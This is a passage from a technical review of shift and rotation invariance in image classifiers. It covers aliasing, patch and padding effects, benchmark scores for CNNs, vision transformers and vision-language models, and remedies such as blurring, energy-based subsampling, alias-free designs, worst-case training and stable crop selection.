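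Alabau-Bosque and colleagues also found regular bands in a modified VGG-16 on digits enlarged to 128 and 256 pixels. The bands were faint, with accuracy losses of at most about 0.04 at 128 pixels, where the unmodified network lost nearly all its accuracy at some shifts. They attribute the bands to pooling, but the bands ran only vertically, so only horizontal shifts mattered. Pooling works the same way in both directions, so it can't explain this by itself. The upright strokes of digits, which change sharply from left to right, may be part of the reason, but this is a guess.

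A vision transformer usually cuts the image into patches that don't overlap, so its patch size acts as the stride. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss plotted the probability that DINOv2 gave to the true class over 32 neighbouring crops of a 256-pixel photograph. The probability for "golf ball" changed drastically when the crop moved by a few pixels. In further plots, the probabilities for a black widow, a water bottle and a Yorkshire terrier clearly oscillated, which Shifman and Weiss attribute to the patches.

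They don't state a period. DINOv2's patches are 14 pixels wide, so 32 positions cover little more than two cycles, and the plots show a handful of chosen photographs. The explanation is plausible, but a tester who wants to rely on it needs a longer range and more images. One way is to record the probability $p(s)$ of the true class at each shift $s$ and compute

$$D(k) = \text{average of } |p(s+k) - p(s)|$$

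over all photographs and starting positions. If patches are the cause, $D$ should dip at $k = 14$, 28 and 42. If it only climbs and levels off, something else is at work. The terrier photograph offers 88 horizontal positions with the whole dog in view, enough for six patch widths. In ResNet-50 the pattern is less clean, because a shift of 16 pixels realigns four of the five halvings and should produce a partial dip of its own.

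Mapping the output over both horizontal and vertical shifts is also useful. Shifman and Weiss used DINOv2 to find the nearest picture to each of 32 × 32 = 1,024 crops of one photograph of a lens cap. As the crop moved steadily, the nearest picture switched back and forth among four pictures.

### Tracing the fault to a layer

Someone with access to the network can also test which layers cause the instability. Azulay and Weiss attached new output layers at different depths of three pretrained networks and trained them to name ImageNet classes. With an output layer attached early in the network, a one-pixel crop shift changed the prediction less than 5 percent of the time, and this share rose with depth. The increase is unlikely to be an artefact of the method, because early layers make weak classifiers, which probably have more near-ties between classes and so should flip more often.

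Gruver and colleagues use the Lie derivative, which measures how fast the output changes at the very start of a transformation. For class scores $f(x)$ and a shift by a tiny amount $t$ it is

$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \lim_{t \to 0} \frac{f(T_t x) - f(x)}{t}$$

A perfectly invariant classifier has a value of zero. To summarise a network in one number, they square the size of this derivative, divide by the number of outputs and average over images. The derivative also splits into one contribution per layer:

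$$\mathcal{L}f = \sum_i J_i\, \mathcal{L}f_i$$

Here $\mathcal{L}f_i$ is the error that layer $i$ introduces, and $J_i$ describes how strongly the later layers amplify or dampen it.

On 100 ImageNet images, much of the error in convolutional networks came from layers that skip positions and from nonlinearities. In vision transformers, the initial cut into patches contributed most, and the rest came fairly evenly from the other nonlinear steps. The breakdown for ResNet-50 was almost the same for rotation and rescaling as for shifts, which Gruver and colleagues take as evidence that aliasing is the common source. They note that the contributions can partly cancel, so their sizes don't have to add up to the total error.

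They also warn that tests with whole-pixel shifts miss aliasing completely. This is true of a single layer that keeps every position, because its nonlinearity preserves shifts by whole positions. But it is too strong for a whole network, where a one-pixel shift of the image becomes a shift of half a position after the first stride of 2, so whole-pixel tests do catch errors in later layers. A tester who suspects the early layers should add fractional shifts.

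Some tools miss aliasing. Schlesinger and colleagues check whether pictures that produce similar responses in a layer still do so after a rotation. When they made a network skip positions without blurring first, its equivariance error rose from 0.134 to 0.217, but their similarity measure did not detect the loss. Blurring first brought the error back to 0.153. They also ran the measure on the raw pixels with no network, a control worth copying. This gave exactly zero at quarter turns and about 0.0001 at other angles, so interpolation explained very little of the peaks of 0.04 to 0.51 that they had found in their models.

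### Photographs unlike the training set

Training on random crops should repair some of this damage, since the network could learn filters smooth enough to prevent aliasing when the stride subsamples their outputs. But Azulay and Weiss argue that the network learns only partial invariance, because training does not reward stability on images unlike those in the training set.

ImageNet's photographs tend to show objects in a narrow range of sizes and positions. To measure this photographer bias, Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes in ImageNet's photographs of Tibetan terriers and recorded their positions and the distance between them. Almost all the photographs were centred close-ups of the face, so the terrier on the lawn, whose whole body fills less than half of the picture's width, would be unusual in its class. They also ran a statistical test on all of ImageNet's categories and described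 the dataset as "extremely biased" in the sizes and locations of its objects.

Their test of this explanation needs a number for how usual a photograph is. They took the features that ResNet-50 computes just before its final layer, $h(x)$, and averaged the correlation with the ten most similar training photographs $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$:

$$\text{typicality}(x) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \text{corr}\big(h(x), h(z_j)\big)$$

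They then plotted the one-pixel flip rate against typicality for 1,000 centre-cropped validation photographs. The rate rose from almost zero on typical photographs to nearly 30 percent on the least typical, the contrast mentioned earlier. Three networks gave similar curves, although the typicality scores came from only one of them.

Another possible explanation is that a network is usually less confident about unfamiliar pictures, and a low-confidence answer flips more easily even if the shift disturbs the network no more than usual. Confidence also affects Azulay and Weiss's other measure, the change in probability. When the top class has a probability of 0.5, a small change in its score moves the probability about 25 times as far as when it has 0.99. In their appendix, one network's confidence also predicted how stable other networks were, but less well than typicality did, so typicality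 seems to capture something more than confidence. A tester can check the confidence explanation directly by comparing the raw scores, before the network turns them into probabilities.

The confidence result is also useful in practice because computing typicality requires the training set, which the makers of many large models don't release. Anyone can compute the confidence of a public network, though it is a weaker substitute for typicality.

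Two other experiments support the idea that familiarity matters. On CIFAR-10, Azulay and Weiss trained one ResNet-50 on shrunken images placed at varying positions on a black background, another on enlarged and cropped images, and a third on unaltered images. Extra training images helped mainly within the range of sizes they covered. Gruver and colleagues found that networks were less equivariant on ImageNet's test images than on its training images, and that the gap was larger for tissue slides and photographs of the retina. Tissue slides keep their class at any angle, so an ImageNet network may be least invariant on the images for which a tester can fairly demand the most invariance.

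The tester can group the test photographs by how typical they are and plot the flip rate for each group. If the rate falls to almost zero for typical photographs, that suggests the training set is a cause. Aliasing could still contribute, because stride allows a network's scores to change when the image moves, and training prevents this only for images similar to those in the training set.

### Networks that know where things are

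The proof above assumed that no response falls off the edge of the map. When one does, the network's output can depend on where an object is. Suppose a row of five pixels has one bright pixel, and a filter responds at each position to the pixel on its right. If the bright pixel is last, the filter responds at the fourth position. If it is first, the response would fall outside the row and is lost. The largest response over the row is 1 when the bright pixel is last and 0 when it is first, so even a network that discards position at the end can give different outputs for the two.

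In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Kayhan and van Gemert trained a two-dimensional convolutional network whose single layer had one 5 by 5 filter, and kept only the filter's largest response. The network learned to tell perfectly whether the same picture was in the top left or the bottom right corner of the frame.

Deeper networks carry location information from the border far into the image. Kayhan and van Gemert shrank ImageNet photographs to 56 pixels, put each in one of two opposite corners of a 112-pixel black square, and surrounded the square with wider and wider black borders. ResNet-18 could still tell the corners apart with a 128-pixel border. No pixel in a 224-pixel image is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so the effect can reach the whole image. BagNet-33, whose features each depend on only 33 by 33 pixels, failed far from the border. Networks trained from scratch on the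 task detected location from furthest away, followed by those with frozen ImageNet filters and then those with frozen random filters.

Islam, Jia and Bruce (*How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, 2020) tested whether ordinary ImageNet networks encode position without being trained to. They froze the networks and trained a single extra layer to turn their features into a picture that brightens steadily from left to right. This target was the same for every input, so the layer could succeed only if the features encoded each point's position. The table gives the correlation between the layer's output and the target, where 1 is a perfect match.

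| Features from | Photographs | All-black images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image alone, no network | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The all-black images are the strongest evidence because they contain nothing to locate. Islam and colleagues trace the position information to zero-padding, the rows of zeros that most networks add around each map to keep its size. In a larger follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), Islam, Kowal and colleagues report that networks without padding don't encode position, and that position information can help or hurt depending on the task. It helps when photographs are framed predictably, since sofas tend to be low in the picture and sky high.

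Most vision transformers add a code for each patch's grid position to the patch's content, because the network would otherwise treat the patches as an unordered collection. The same patch of fur is therefore a different input at the left of the image than at the right, so these networks don't need the image borders to get position information.

Both experiments show that position is available, but not that a given classifier uses it to choose a class. Kayhan and van Gemert's second experiment tests whether a network uses it. One class is a red shape left of a green one, and the other is the reverse. In training, the first class always appears at the top and the second at the bottom. One test set keeps this arrangement and the other swaps it. A network that ignores location would score the same on both, so any gap between the scores measures a network's reliance on location. A tester can do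 something similar with photographs by comparing accuracy when a class is in its usual position with accuracy when it is in a position that another class usually occupies.

### Telling the causes apart

Several causes can act in the same network, so the tester has to change one thing at a time. Black canvases help by isolating the effect of position. The overall step in the table is 32 pixels for ResNet-50 and one patch width for a transformer.

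| Test | What differs between the two pictures | How to read a change in the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Move by one overall step on a black canvas | Only the position in the frame | The network uses absolute position |
| Move by half a step on the same canvas | Position, and alignment with the sampling grid | Aliasing, if the change is larger than for the full step |
| Move the crop window by one overall step | Position, and the scene at the edges | A reaction to the new scene, if the change is larger than on the canvas |
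| Move the crop window by one pixel, for familiar and unfamiliar photographs | Mainly alignment, with a sliver of new scene | Narrow training data, if mostly unfamiliar photographs flip |

The comparisons are only meaningful as averages over many photographs, since a single score can return to its old value by coincidence. The new scene needs its own row because Shifman and Weiss found that a network guaranteed to be invariant to cyclic shifts could still change its output after a one-pixel crop shift.

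### Architecture or training data

Researchers disagree about whether a network's design or its training matters more for invariance. The traditional view, which goes back to Fukushima, favoured design. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, challenged it by comparing a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, each before and after training on ImageNet. They measured how far a transformation moved an image's features and compared that distance $d$ with the typical distance $b$ between two unrelated images:

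$$\text{invariance} = \frac{b-d}{b}$$

A value of 1 means that the features don't change, and a value near 0 means that the features of a shifted dog photo are as far from those of the original as a random photograph's are.

Training made both networks much less sensitive to shifts. The transformer was slightly more invariant than the ResNet after training, and it was also more invariant before training. The untrained ResNet was equivariant, though, because convolution made its features shift with the image instead of staying constant. Training made both kinds of network less invariant to rotation and shear, which is consistent with a dataset of mostly upright photographs.

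Bouchacourt and colleagues conclude that the training images are the main source of invariance and that random crops add only a little. However, altering the training images did raise accuracy in their tests. ResNet-18 scored 63.5 percent without alterations, 69.1 percent with random shifts of up to 30 percent of the image, and 70.1 percent with the full random resized crop. Shifts alone produced 86 percent of the gain, which would be odd if convolution had already made the network invariant to shifts. But shifting also changes what is visible at the edges of the image, so better invariance may not explain the whole gain.

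Gruver and colleagues widened the comparison to 410 pretrained classifiers, including convolutional networks, transformers and mixers, which exchange information between patches by matrix multiplication. More accurate models had lower equivariance error. Among models of equal accuracy, convolutional networks had no significant advantage, and many trained transformers were more equivariant than convolutional networks. Training also made a large difference. Better training methods or more data improved the equivariance of ResNeXt-50, a close relative of ResNet-50, about as much as added blurring improved that of ResNet-50.

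Invariance and accuracy are strongly correlated, but either could cause the other, or both could result from a shared cause such as model size. The correlation also seems to conflict with Fawzi and Frossard's earlier finding that accuracy is a poor guide to invariance, although they compared a few small networks rather than hundreds of large ones.

In October 2026, Schlesinger and colleagues raised a more technical objection to Gruver and colleagues' measure. On rotated sets of points, a network that was equivariant by construction had an error of 0.9999, the worst of four networks, while an untrained network had the best, 0.25. The measure assumes how the output should respond to a rotation, and that assumption is wrong for some designs. It also gives a low error to a network that is barely sensitive to its input, and the untrained network's sensitivity was less than 1/700 of the others'.

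This is a serious problem for comparing layers in networks built for rotation. It probably matters less for comparing the 410 classifiers, because class scores should stay the same under a shift, so the assumption is correct there. Gruver and colleagues also counted how often predictions stayed the same under whole-pixel shifts, a measure that doesn't depend on how large the scores are, and found a similar trend.

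Architecture still matters when invariance must be guaranteed. Azulay and Weiss trained two small networks on CIFAR-10, one with strides and one without. Both reached about 80 percent accuracy, but the one without strides was perfectly invariant to translation, even for shrunken images on a black background, which were not in its training data. More training data cannot guarantee this. Removing strides requires more computation, because a network that keeps every position of a 224-pixel image has 1,024 times as many positions in its last map as ResNet-50.

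## What current models score and what the remedies change

Removing every stride takes too much computation for everyday use, so researchers look for remedies that need less. In *Lost in Translation* (2024), Shifman and Weiss measured how sensitive classifiers are to small translations. They resized ImageNet photographs to 256 by 256 pixels, drew 1,000 at random from those whose object lies inside every 224-pixel crop, and moved the crop by up to 1, 3, 5 or 9 whole pixels in each direction.

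### One shift, two scores

Shifman and Weiss scored two outputs of each network, the predicted class and the picture of the same class that is nearest in the network's internal features. The table gives the percentage of photographs for which no allowed shift changed the output. All the networks date from 2024 or earlier. OpenCLIP is an openly published network trained to match two billion pictures with their captions, and ConvNeXt-T is a smaller version of ConvNeXt-L. The last row is the alias-free network of Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, which is built on ConvNeXt-T.

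| Network | Accuracy | Nearest picture kept, 1 pixel | Class kept, 1 pixel | Class kept, 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 46.3 | 86.5 | 69.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3 | 59.2 | 89.8 | 75.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5 | 65.6 | 94.4 | 85.7 |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3 | 57.0 | 85.4 | 65.3 |
| DINOv2 | 84.1 | 62.4 | 93.5 | 84.2 |
| Alias-free ConvNeXt-T | 74.9 | 89.8 | 97.3 | 87.7 |

For DINOv2, at least one of the one-pixel shifts changed the nearest picture for 38 percent of the photographs, but the predicted class changed for under 7 percent. The abstract of *Lost in Translation* leads with the first kind of failure, reporting that a one-pixel shift can significantly change the representation of approximately 40 percent of test images. Quoting that figure as a classifier's failure rate overstates the rate nearly sixfold for DINOv2 and threefold for OpenCLIP.

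"Significantly" is also a strong word for what the test detects, because a tiny change in the features can swap the order of two golf ball photographs that are almost equally similar to the test picture. Shifman and Weiss chose this measure because it is hard to say how large a change in a list of 500 to 2,000 numbers is negligible. The class column is the relevant one for a classifier.

The table also suggests that large training sets do not solve the problem. OpenCLIP kept the same predicted class less often than ResNet-50 at every shift size, although ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet. In this test, OpenCLIP classified each picture by comparing it with labelled neighbours, while the other networks in the table used a trained output layer. That difference may make OpenCLIP's predictions somewhat less stable. DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-L scored too close together to rank on 1,000 photographs.

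### Rotation scores from 2026

*What DINO saw* (2026) tested DINOv2 on segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every part of a picture. This is a test of equivariance, so the experiment turned the network's features back before scoring them. The average overlap between predicted and true regions, measured by intersection over union, was 0.762 for untouched pictures, 0.760 after a cyclic shift, 0.456 after a quarter turn and 0.476 after a vertical flip.

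A version of DINOv2 with a different position encoding scored 0.769 both with and without the cyclic shift, but only 0.445 after the quarter turn. Weakening the network's dependence on position therefore did not help with rotation. Some of the loss may come from the output layer, which was trained on upright images, rather than from DINOv2 itself.

Vision-language models, which take pictures and text and reply in text, look much better at first sight. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (April 2026), Qiu, Meurer and colleagues tested six of them on pictures of seven kinds of object, such as dogs, guitars and houses. Each prompt held an upright picture and a copy rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. They asked the models to name the object from the seven options and, in a separate question, whether rotating the first picture could give the second. They also showed the models pairs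 of handwritten characters from 50 scripts, rotated by 10 to 90 degrees. The table gives the percentage of correct names and the percentage of rotated copies that each model recognised as such.

| Model | Object named, photographs | Turned copy recognised, photographs | Turned copy recognised, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 99.0 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 85.3 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 100 | 55.3 | 13.6 |
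| Qwen3-VL-30B | 100 | 29.2 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100 | 18.8 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100 | 0.5 | 2.1 |

The perfect naming scores are weak evidence of invariance. The prompt also included the upright picture, so a model could name the object from it alone, and seven broad categories are far easier to tell apart than ImageNet's 1,000. On sketches, which contain less visual information, naming accuracy fell to between 94.5 and 97.5 percent.

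The low scores in the other columns are also hard to interpret, because they partly reflect the weaker models' tendency to answer "no" to almost every pair, whether or not the pictures matched. Qiu and colleagues found that adding two worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-5.2's recognition of rotated Malayalam characters from 34 to 85 percent. The same examples raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's recognition from 6 to 51 percent, but its false matches also rose, from 2 to 34 percent.

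A proper flip test of such a model would present one picture per conversation with a long list of classes, and compare the answers for the upright and rotated versions. Because these models can give different answers to the same input, the tester should ask about the upright picture twice and subtract the flips that occur without rotation.

The one claim of a complete repair comes from the thesis *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), which reports that further training on rotated images fully corrected the rotation failures of Gemma-3, an open model. The evidence is four qualitative labels for the model's descriptions, such as whether the scene stayed the same, and is much weaker than a search over angles would provide.

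### Blurring before skipping

The oldest remedy from signal processing is to blur a feature map before discarding positions. Max-pooling with a stride of 2 takes the largest value in each small window and skips every second window. Taking the maximum is harmless because the maxima move along with the image, so Zhang takes the maximum at every position, blurs the result, and then skips every second position.

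His example is the cyclic signal 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1. Taking the maximum of each value and its right-hand neighbour gives 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1. The first two rows of the table show the result of keeping every second value, with and without a blur of weights 1/4, 1/2, 1/4. The third row applies the remedy from the next subsection.

| Which values stay | Original | Shifted by one place | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
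| Every second one | 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 2 and 4 |
| Every second one, after a blur | 0.5 1 0.5 1 | 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 | 3 and 3 |
| The half with more energy | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 4 and 4 |

The blur makes the sums equal, but the values still differ. A later threshold at 0.8 would keep two values in one case and none in the other, which is the weakness Azulay and Weiss identified.

In 2019 Zhang trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the slightly wider blur 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. The network then gave two random shifts of a photograph the same label 91.3 percent of the time, up from 89.2 percent without the blur. ResNet-101, which has about twice as many layers, scored 89.8 percent without it. ResNet-50's accuracy also rose, from 76.2 to 77.0 percent, which surprised Zhang because blurring discards information. On ImageNet-P, the chance that the label changed between neighbouring frames fell from 4.9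 to 3.8 percent for translation, from 6.8 to 5.7 percent for rotation and from 11.3 to 9.5 percent for rescaling.

On a small VGG network for CIFAR-10, taking the maximum at every position and applying the widest blur added a modest 12.3 percent to the running time. Zhang left the first stride of ResNet-50 unchanged because computing that layer at full resolution would have taken a lot of computation, so some aliasing remains.

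Blur helps only up to a point. When the CIFAR-10 network had already trained on shifted images, the widest blur raised consistency from 96.6 to 98.8 percent but lowered accuracy from 93.8 to 93.2 percent. Zhang also let the network adjust the blur during ordinary training, which rewards correct answers but has no term for stable ones, and consistency with the five-value filter fell from 98.4 to 97.3 percent.

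### Choosing which positions to keep

A stride of 2 divides a feature map into four interleaved grids and always keeps the grid in the same position, even when a shift has moved different values there. The layer in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) instead computes the energy of each grid, which is the sum of its squared values, and keeps the grid with the most. A cyclic shift only reorders the four grids, so the layer keeps the same values every time. In the example above, it keeps the values 1 1 1 1 in both cases, because their energy is 4 and the other half's is 2.

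The energy rule's invariance survives thresholds, unlike that of blurring, because the kept values are identical rather than similar. It also holds before any training. On ImageNet, with cyclic shifts of up to 32 pixels, ResNet-18 kept its answer 80.4 percent of the time in its usual form, 87.9 percent with blurring and 100 percent with the energy rule. The corresponding accuracies were 64.9, 66.9 and 67.1 percent, which are low because none of these networks had seen shifted images in training. The invariance fails only when two grids have equal energy, which happened for between 2 and 10 of the 50,000 photographs when a blur was added to the energy rule.

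The energy rule's advantage is clearest on unfamiliar images. When Chaman and Dokmanić turned the CIFAR-10 test images upside down, consistency fell from 98.2 to 89.2 percent for a network with blurring and from 97.8 to 84.9 percent for one trained on shifted images. It stayed at 100 percent for a network using the energy rule.

Shifting a picture by half a pixel changes its values everywhere, so its four grids are no longer a reordering of the original ones. When Michaeli and Soudry put the energy rule into a transformer in 2025, the network kept its answer under every whole-pixel cyclic shift but under only 94.0 percent of half-pixel shifts.

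### Networks designed without aliasing

Alias-free networks are designed to handle fractional shifts as well. They filter out detail too fine for the smaller grid a stride produces. Nonlinearities can also create new fine detail, so the network enlarges its feature map before applying each one, then filters and shrinks the map afterwards. This can be exact with a polynomial nonlinearity, because squaring a signal at most doubles its highest frequency, so a known amount of enlargement is enough.

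Transformers need more changes. Standard attention compares every patch with every other patch, and a sub-pixel shift alters what each patch contains. The *Alias-Free ViT* of Michaeli and Soudry starts from XCiT, a transformer that compares feature channels instead. If $K$ and $V$ are two sets of feature maps that the network computes from the image, each entry in the comparison is a sum over all positions $n$:

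$$(K^\top V)_{ij} = \sum_n K_i[n]\, V_j[n]$$

When the image shifts cyclically, both maps shift together, so the sum stays the same. This also holds for fractional shifts, provided the maps contain no detail finer than their sampling can represent. Michaeli and Soudry also removed the positional encoding and replaced the single cut into patches with several small, filtered steps.

The table shows their 2025 ImageNet results, in percent, for three versions of XCiT-Small under cyclic shifts. The two worst-case columns are not directly comparable because the whole-pixel search covered shifts of up to six pixels and the half-pixel search only up to three.

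| Version | Accuracy | Answer kept, whole-pixel | Answer kept, half-pixel | Worst-case accuracy, whole-pixel | Worst-case accuracy, half-pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 70.9 | 71.3 |
| Energy rule | 81.3 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 81.3 | 78.2 |
| Alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 81.3 | 81.1 |

The alias-free version loses 0.2 points of accuracy and gains about 10 in the worst case. It keeps a standard nonlinearity because polynomials lowered accuracy too much here, so it falls just short of 100 percent. Its main drawback is computing time. On the same eight graphics processors, training took 69 hours for the ordinary version, 98 for the energy rule and 487 for the alias-free one. Michaeli and Soudry attribute the sevenfold slowdown to the filtering steps, which current hardware runs inefficiently, so it may shrink.

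The alias-free XCiT had better worst-case accuracy under crop shifts and bilinear sub-pixel shifts than the ordinary XCiT, the energy rule and three other transformers, although it was not designed for such shifts. However, its scores were lower than the near-perfect ones it achieved under cyclic shifts.

### Why a cyclic guarantee fails under a crop shift

Every proof in the last two subsections assumes that the shifted image holds exactly the same values as the original, in a different order. A crop shift breaks that assumption because one column leaves, a new one enters, and the padding at the border touches different pixels. Chaman and Dokmanić explain that each layer amplifies these small differences and spreads them inwards, until the network loses its invariance even where it discards no positions. If two grids have nearly equal energy, the new column can also make the energy rule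 choose the other grid, which changes all the kept values at once.

Chaman and Dokmanić tested consistency under shifts on CIFAR-10 by adding three black pixels to every side of each image and cutting out random 32-pixel squares. ResNet-18 kept its answer 90.8 percent of the time in its standard form, 95.1 percent with the energy rule, 95.1 percent with blurring and 96.3 percent with both. Under this more realistic shift, the energy rule's guarantee gave it no advantage over blurring. On ImageNet, the alias-free ConvNeXt-T is guaranteed to give the same answer under cyclic shifts, but a one-pixel crop shift could change its nearest picture for 10 percent of the photographs and its class for nearly 3 percent (last row of the first table).

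The alias-free network's accuracy is also uncertain. Shifman and Weiss measured 74.9 percent on their sample, compared with 78.3 percent for the ordinary ConvNeXt-T. The published figure for the alias-free network on all 50,000 validation photographs is 82.1 percent. The lower measurement may come from the small sample or from the output layer used in the test.

A tester should therefore ask which kind of shift lies behind any published consistency of 100 percent. This is not always obvious. In 2026 Alabau-Bosque and colleagues tiled copies of each picture into a mosaic, moved a window over it by up to 50 pixels, and described the result as free of artificial borders. But because the tiles are identical, the window contains the picture wrapped around, which is a cyclic shift with a seam where opposite edges meet. To reduce the effect of these shifts, they replaced the final dense layers of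 VGG-16 with an average over all positions. This cut the average relative loss under the shifts from 0.09 to 0.05 on 160 ImageNet classes and the number of weights to train from 5.2 million to 82,000. The change is easy to make and sensible for an old design, but ResNet and most of its successors already end with such an average.

### Training on the worst of ten

Changing the training images needs no new architecture. The simplest version applies one random shift and rotation to each training image. Engstrom and colleagues compared it with a harsher version, which draws ten random transformations $T_1, \dots, T_{10}$ for each image and trains on the one with the highest loss:

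$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \max_{1 \le i \le 10} \; \ell\big(f_w(T_i x),\, y\big)$$

A ResNet-50 trained on randomly transformed ImageNet images had a worst-case accuracy of 33 percent over a grid of rotations and translations, barely above the standard network's 31 percent. Training on the worst of ten random transformations of each image, the one with the highest loss, raised it to 53 percent.

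Random training probably fails because it rarely samples the few positions that the network misclassifies, which is also why a single random test misses so many errors. Picking the worst of ten copies of each image concentrates training on those positions, but it requires ten extra forward passes per image. If a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, each training step takes roughly four times as much computation as usual.

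The 53 percent figure dates from 2019 and is still far below ordinary accuracy. It also comes with no guarantee, because training covers only the range and rendering that the developer chose. Engstrom and colleagues' test with mirrored borders showed how much of the gain can disappear when the rendering changes.

### Voting over copies

With voting, the software classifies several slightly shifted and rotated copies of an image and returns the most common answer, without changing the network. Engstrom and colleagues tried adding this to worst-of-ten training.

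Taking a majority vote over randomly transformed copies of an image makes the classifier's most common answer more likely to be the final one. With two candidate classes and eleven copies, a classifier that is right on 80 percent of the positions around the input image gets a correct majority 98.8 percent of the time. If it is right on only 40 percent, the majority is correct about 25 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for a single random copy. Voting therefore helps on images where the classifier fails at a few scattered positions, but lowers accuracy where it fails across a whole region of angles.

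Using eleven copies takes eleven model runs per picture. Averaging over all possible cyclic shifts would give exact invariance to those shifts, but Zhang notes that this takes 1,024 runs for a 32×32-pixel image. Random copies also introduce a new kind of prediction flip, because the same picture can get a different answer each time it is classified. A tester should either fix the list of copies to prevent this or run the whole procedure on the unshifted picture several times to measure it.

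### Choosing a stable crop

Shifman and Weiss's own remedy needs one run of the network and no retraining. Their program scores every crop of the picture and passes only the best-scoring one to the classifier. The score must depend only on the pixels inside the crop, so a crop that appears in both the original and the shifted picture gets the same score in each. It doesn't have to locate the object. In one version, the program multiplies the crop's pixels by a fixed pattern of random numbers, adds up the products and takes the remainder after a division to scramble the result.

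The bound follows from counting. A 150-pixel crop fits into a 256-pixel picture at 256 − 150 + 1 = 107 positions along each side. If the picture may move by one pixel either way, the shifted versions between them contain 109 positions, and all of them share 105. If the best-scoring crop lies among the shared ones, every version contains it, and the classifier receives exactly the same pixels each time. When each position is equally likely to win, the chance of that is

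$$\left(\frac{107 - 2}{107 + 2}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{105}{109}\right)^2 \approx 92.8\%$$

or 93 percent, as Shifman and Weiss round it. For a picture of side $n$, a crop of side $k$ and shifts of up to $\Delta$ pixels, the general form is

$$\text{worst-case consistency} \ge \left(\frac{n-k+1-2\Delta}{n-k+1+2\Delta}\right)^2$$

The bound holds for any classifier, however unstable, and for crop shifts. It applies only on average over pictures and assumes that the scores behave as if they were random. For the same crop size, it falls to 69 percent for shifts of up to five pixels and 51 percent for nine. A larger crop keeps more of the picture but leaves fewer possible positions, and with a 224-pixel crop the bound for one pixel is only 78 percent. Applied to the class output, that bound would be lower than what DINOv2 already achieves unaided.

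Shifman and Weiss started from 224-pixel pictures and chose 140-pixel crops, for which the one-pixel bound is 91.0 percent. The table gives the before and after scores, in percent, with the random pattern.

| Network | Accuracy | Nearest picture kept, 1 pixel | Class kept, 1 pixel | Class kept, 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.1 → 82.7 | 62.4 → 94.7 | 93.5 → 98.7 | 84.2 → 89.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5 → 78.1 | 65.6 → 94.5 | 94.4 → 98.3 | 85.7 → 86.2 |
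| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3 → 73.3 | 59.2 → 93.5 | 89.8 → 97.7 | 75.2 → 82.6 |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3 → 67.8 | 57.0 → 95.2 | 85.4 → 97.9 | 65.3 → 83.8 |

The gain is large at one pixel and much smaller at nine, where ConvNeXt-L hardly benefits. The abstract reports an accuracy drop of only 1 percent, which is about right for DINOv2 but understates the loss for the two ConvNeXt networks, about five points. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, DINOv2 lost 1 point of accuracy, and the share of photographs that kept the same nearest picture rose from 74.9 to 96.7 percent.

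The loss in accuracy is expected, because a 140-pixel crop covers only 39 percent of a 224-pixel picture. The selected crop may cut off the terrier's head, and it will then do so for every shifted version too. If crops can wrap around the edges, the method guarantees the same answer under all whole-pixel cyclic shifts, and DINOv2's accuracy on the full validation set stays at 83.9 percent. The method doesn't yet handle shifts by a fraction of a pixel.

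### When invariance does harm

None of these methods distinguishes transformations that preserve the class from those that change it, but this hardly matters for small shifts. Azulay and Weiss had worried that full translation invariance might reduce accuracy when photographers centre their subjects. However, the alias-free XCiT, which has no positional encoding and pads its feature maps cyclically, had an ImageNet accuracy within 0.2 points of the ordinary XCiT's. Position could still matter for images from a fixed camera.

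Forced invariance does harm in the case of rotation. If a classifier votes over copies of an image at every angle, it gives a 6 and the same shape upside down the same answer, because both produce the same copies. It therefore loses orientation, the only clue that separates many handwritten 6s from 9s.

Training on the worst of ten copies can do harm within a much narrower range. A range of 30 degrees exceeds the 22.5-degree limit for "turn right" and "keep right" signs, so the training set contains some pictures under both labels. Random draws produce these contradictions occasionally, but the worst-of-ten rule selects the copy with the highest loss, so it picks them repeatedly and the network learns to be unsure about upright signs as well. Training therefore needs the same class-by-class limits as the test.

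A highly consistent network can also make many mistakes. On the upside-down CIFAR-10 images, the network with the energy rule gave each image the same label under every cyclic shift, but only 45 percent of those labels were correct. Anyone who applies a remedy should therefore remeasure ordinary and worst-case accuracy for each class, and include some rotations that change the correct class.
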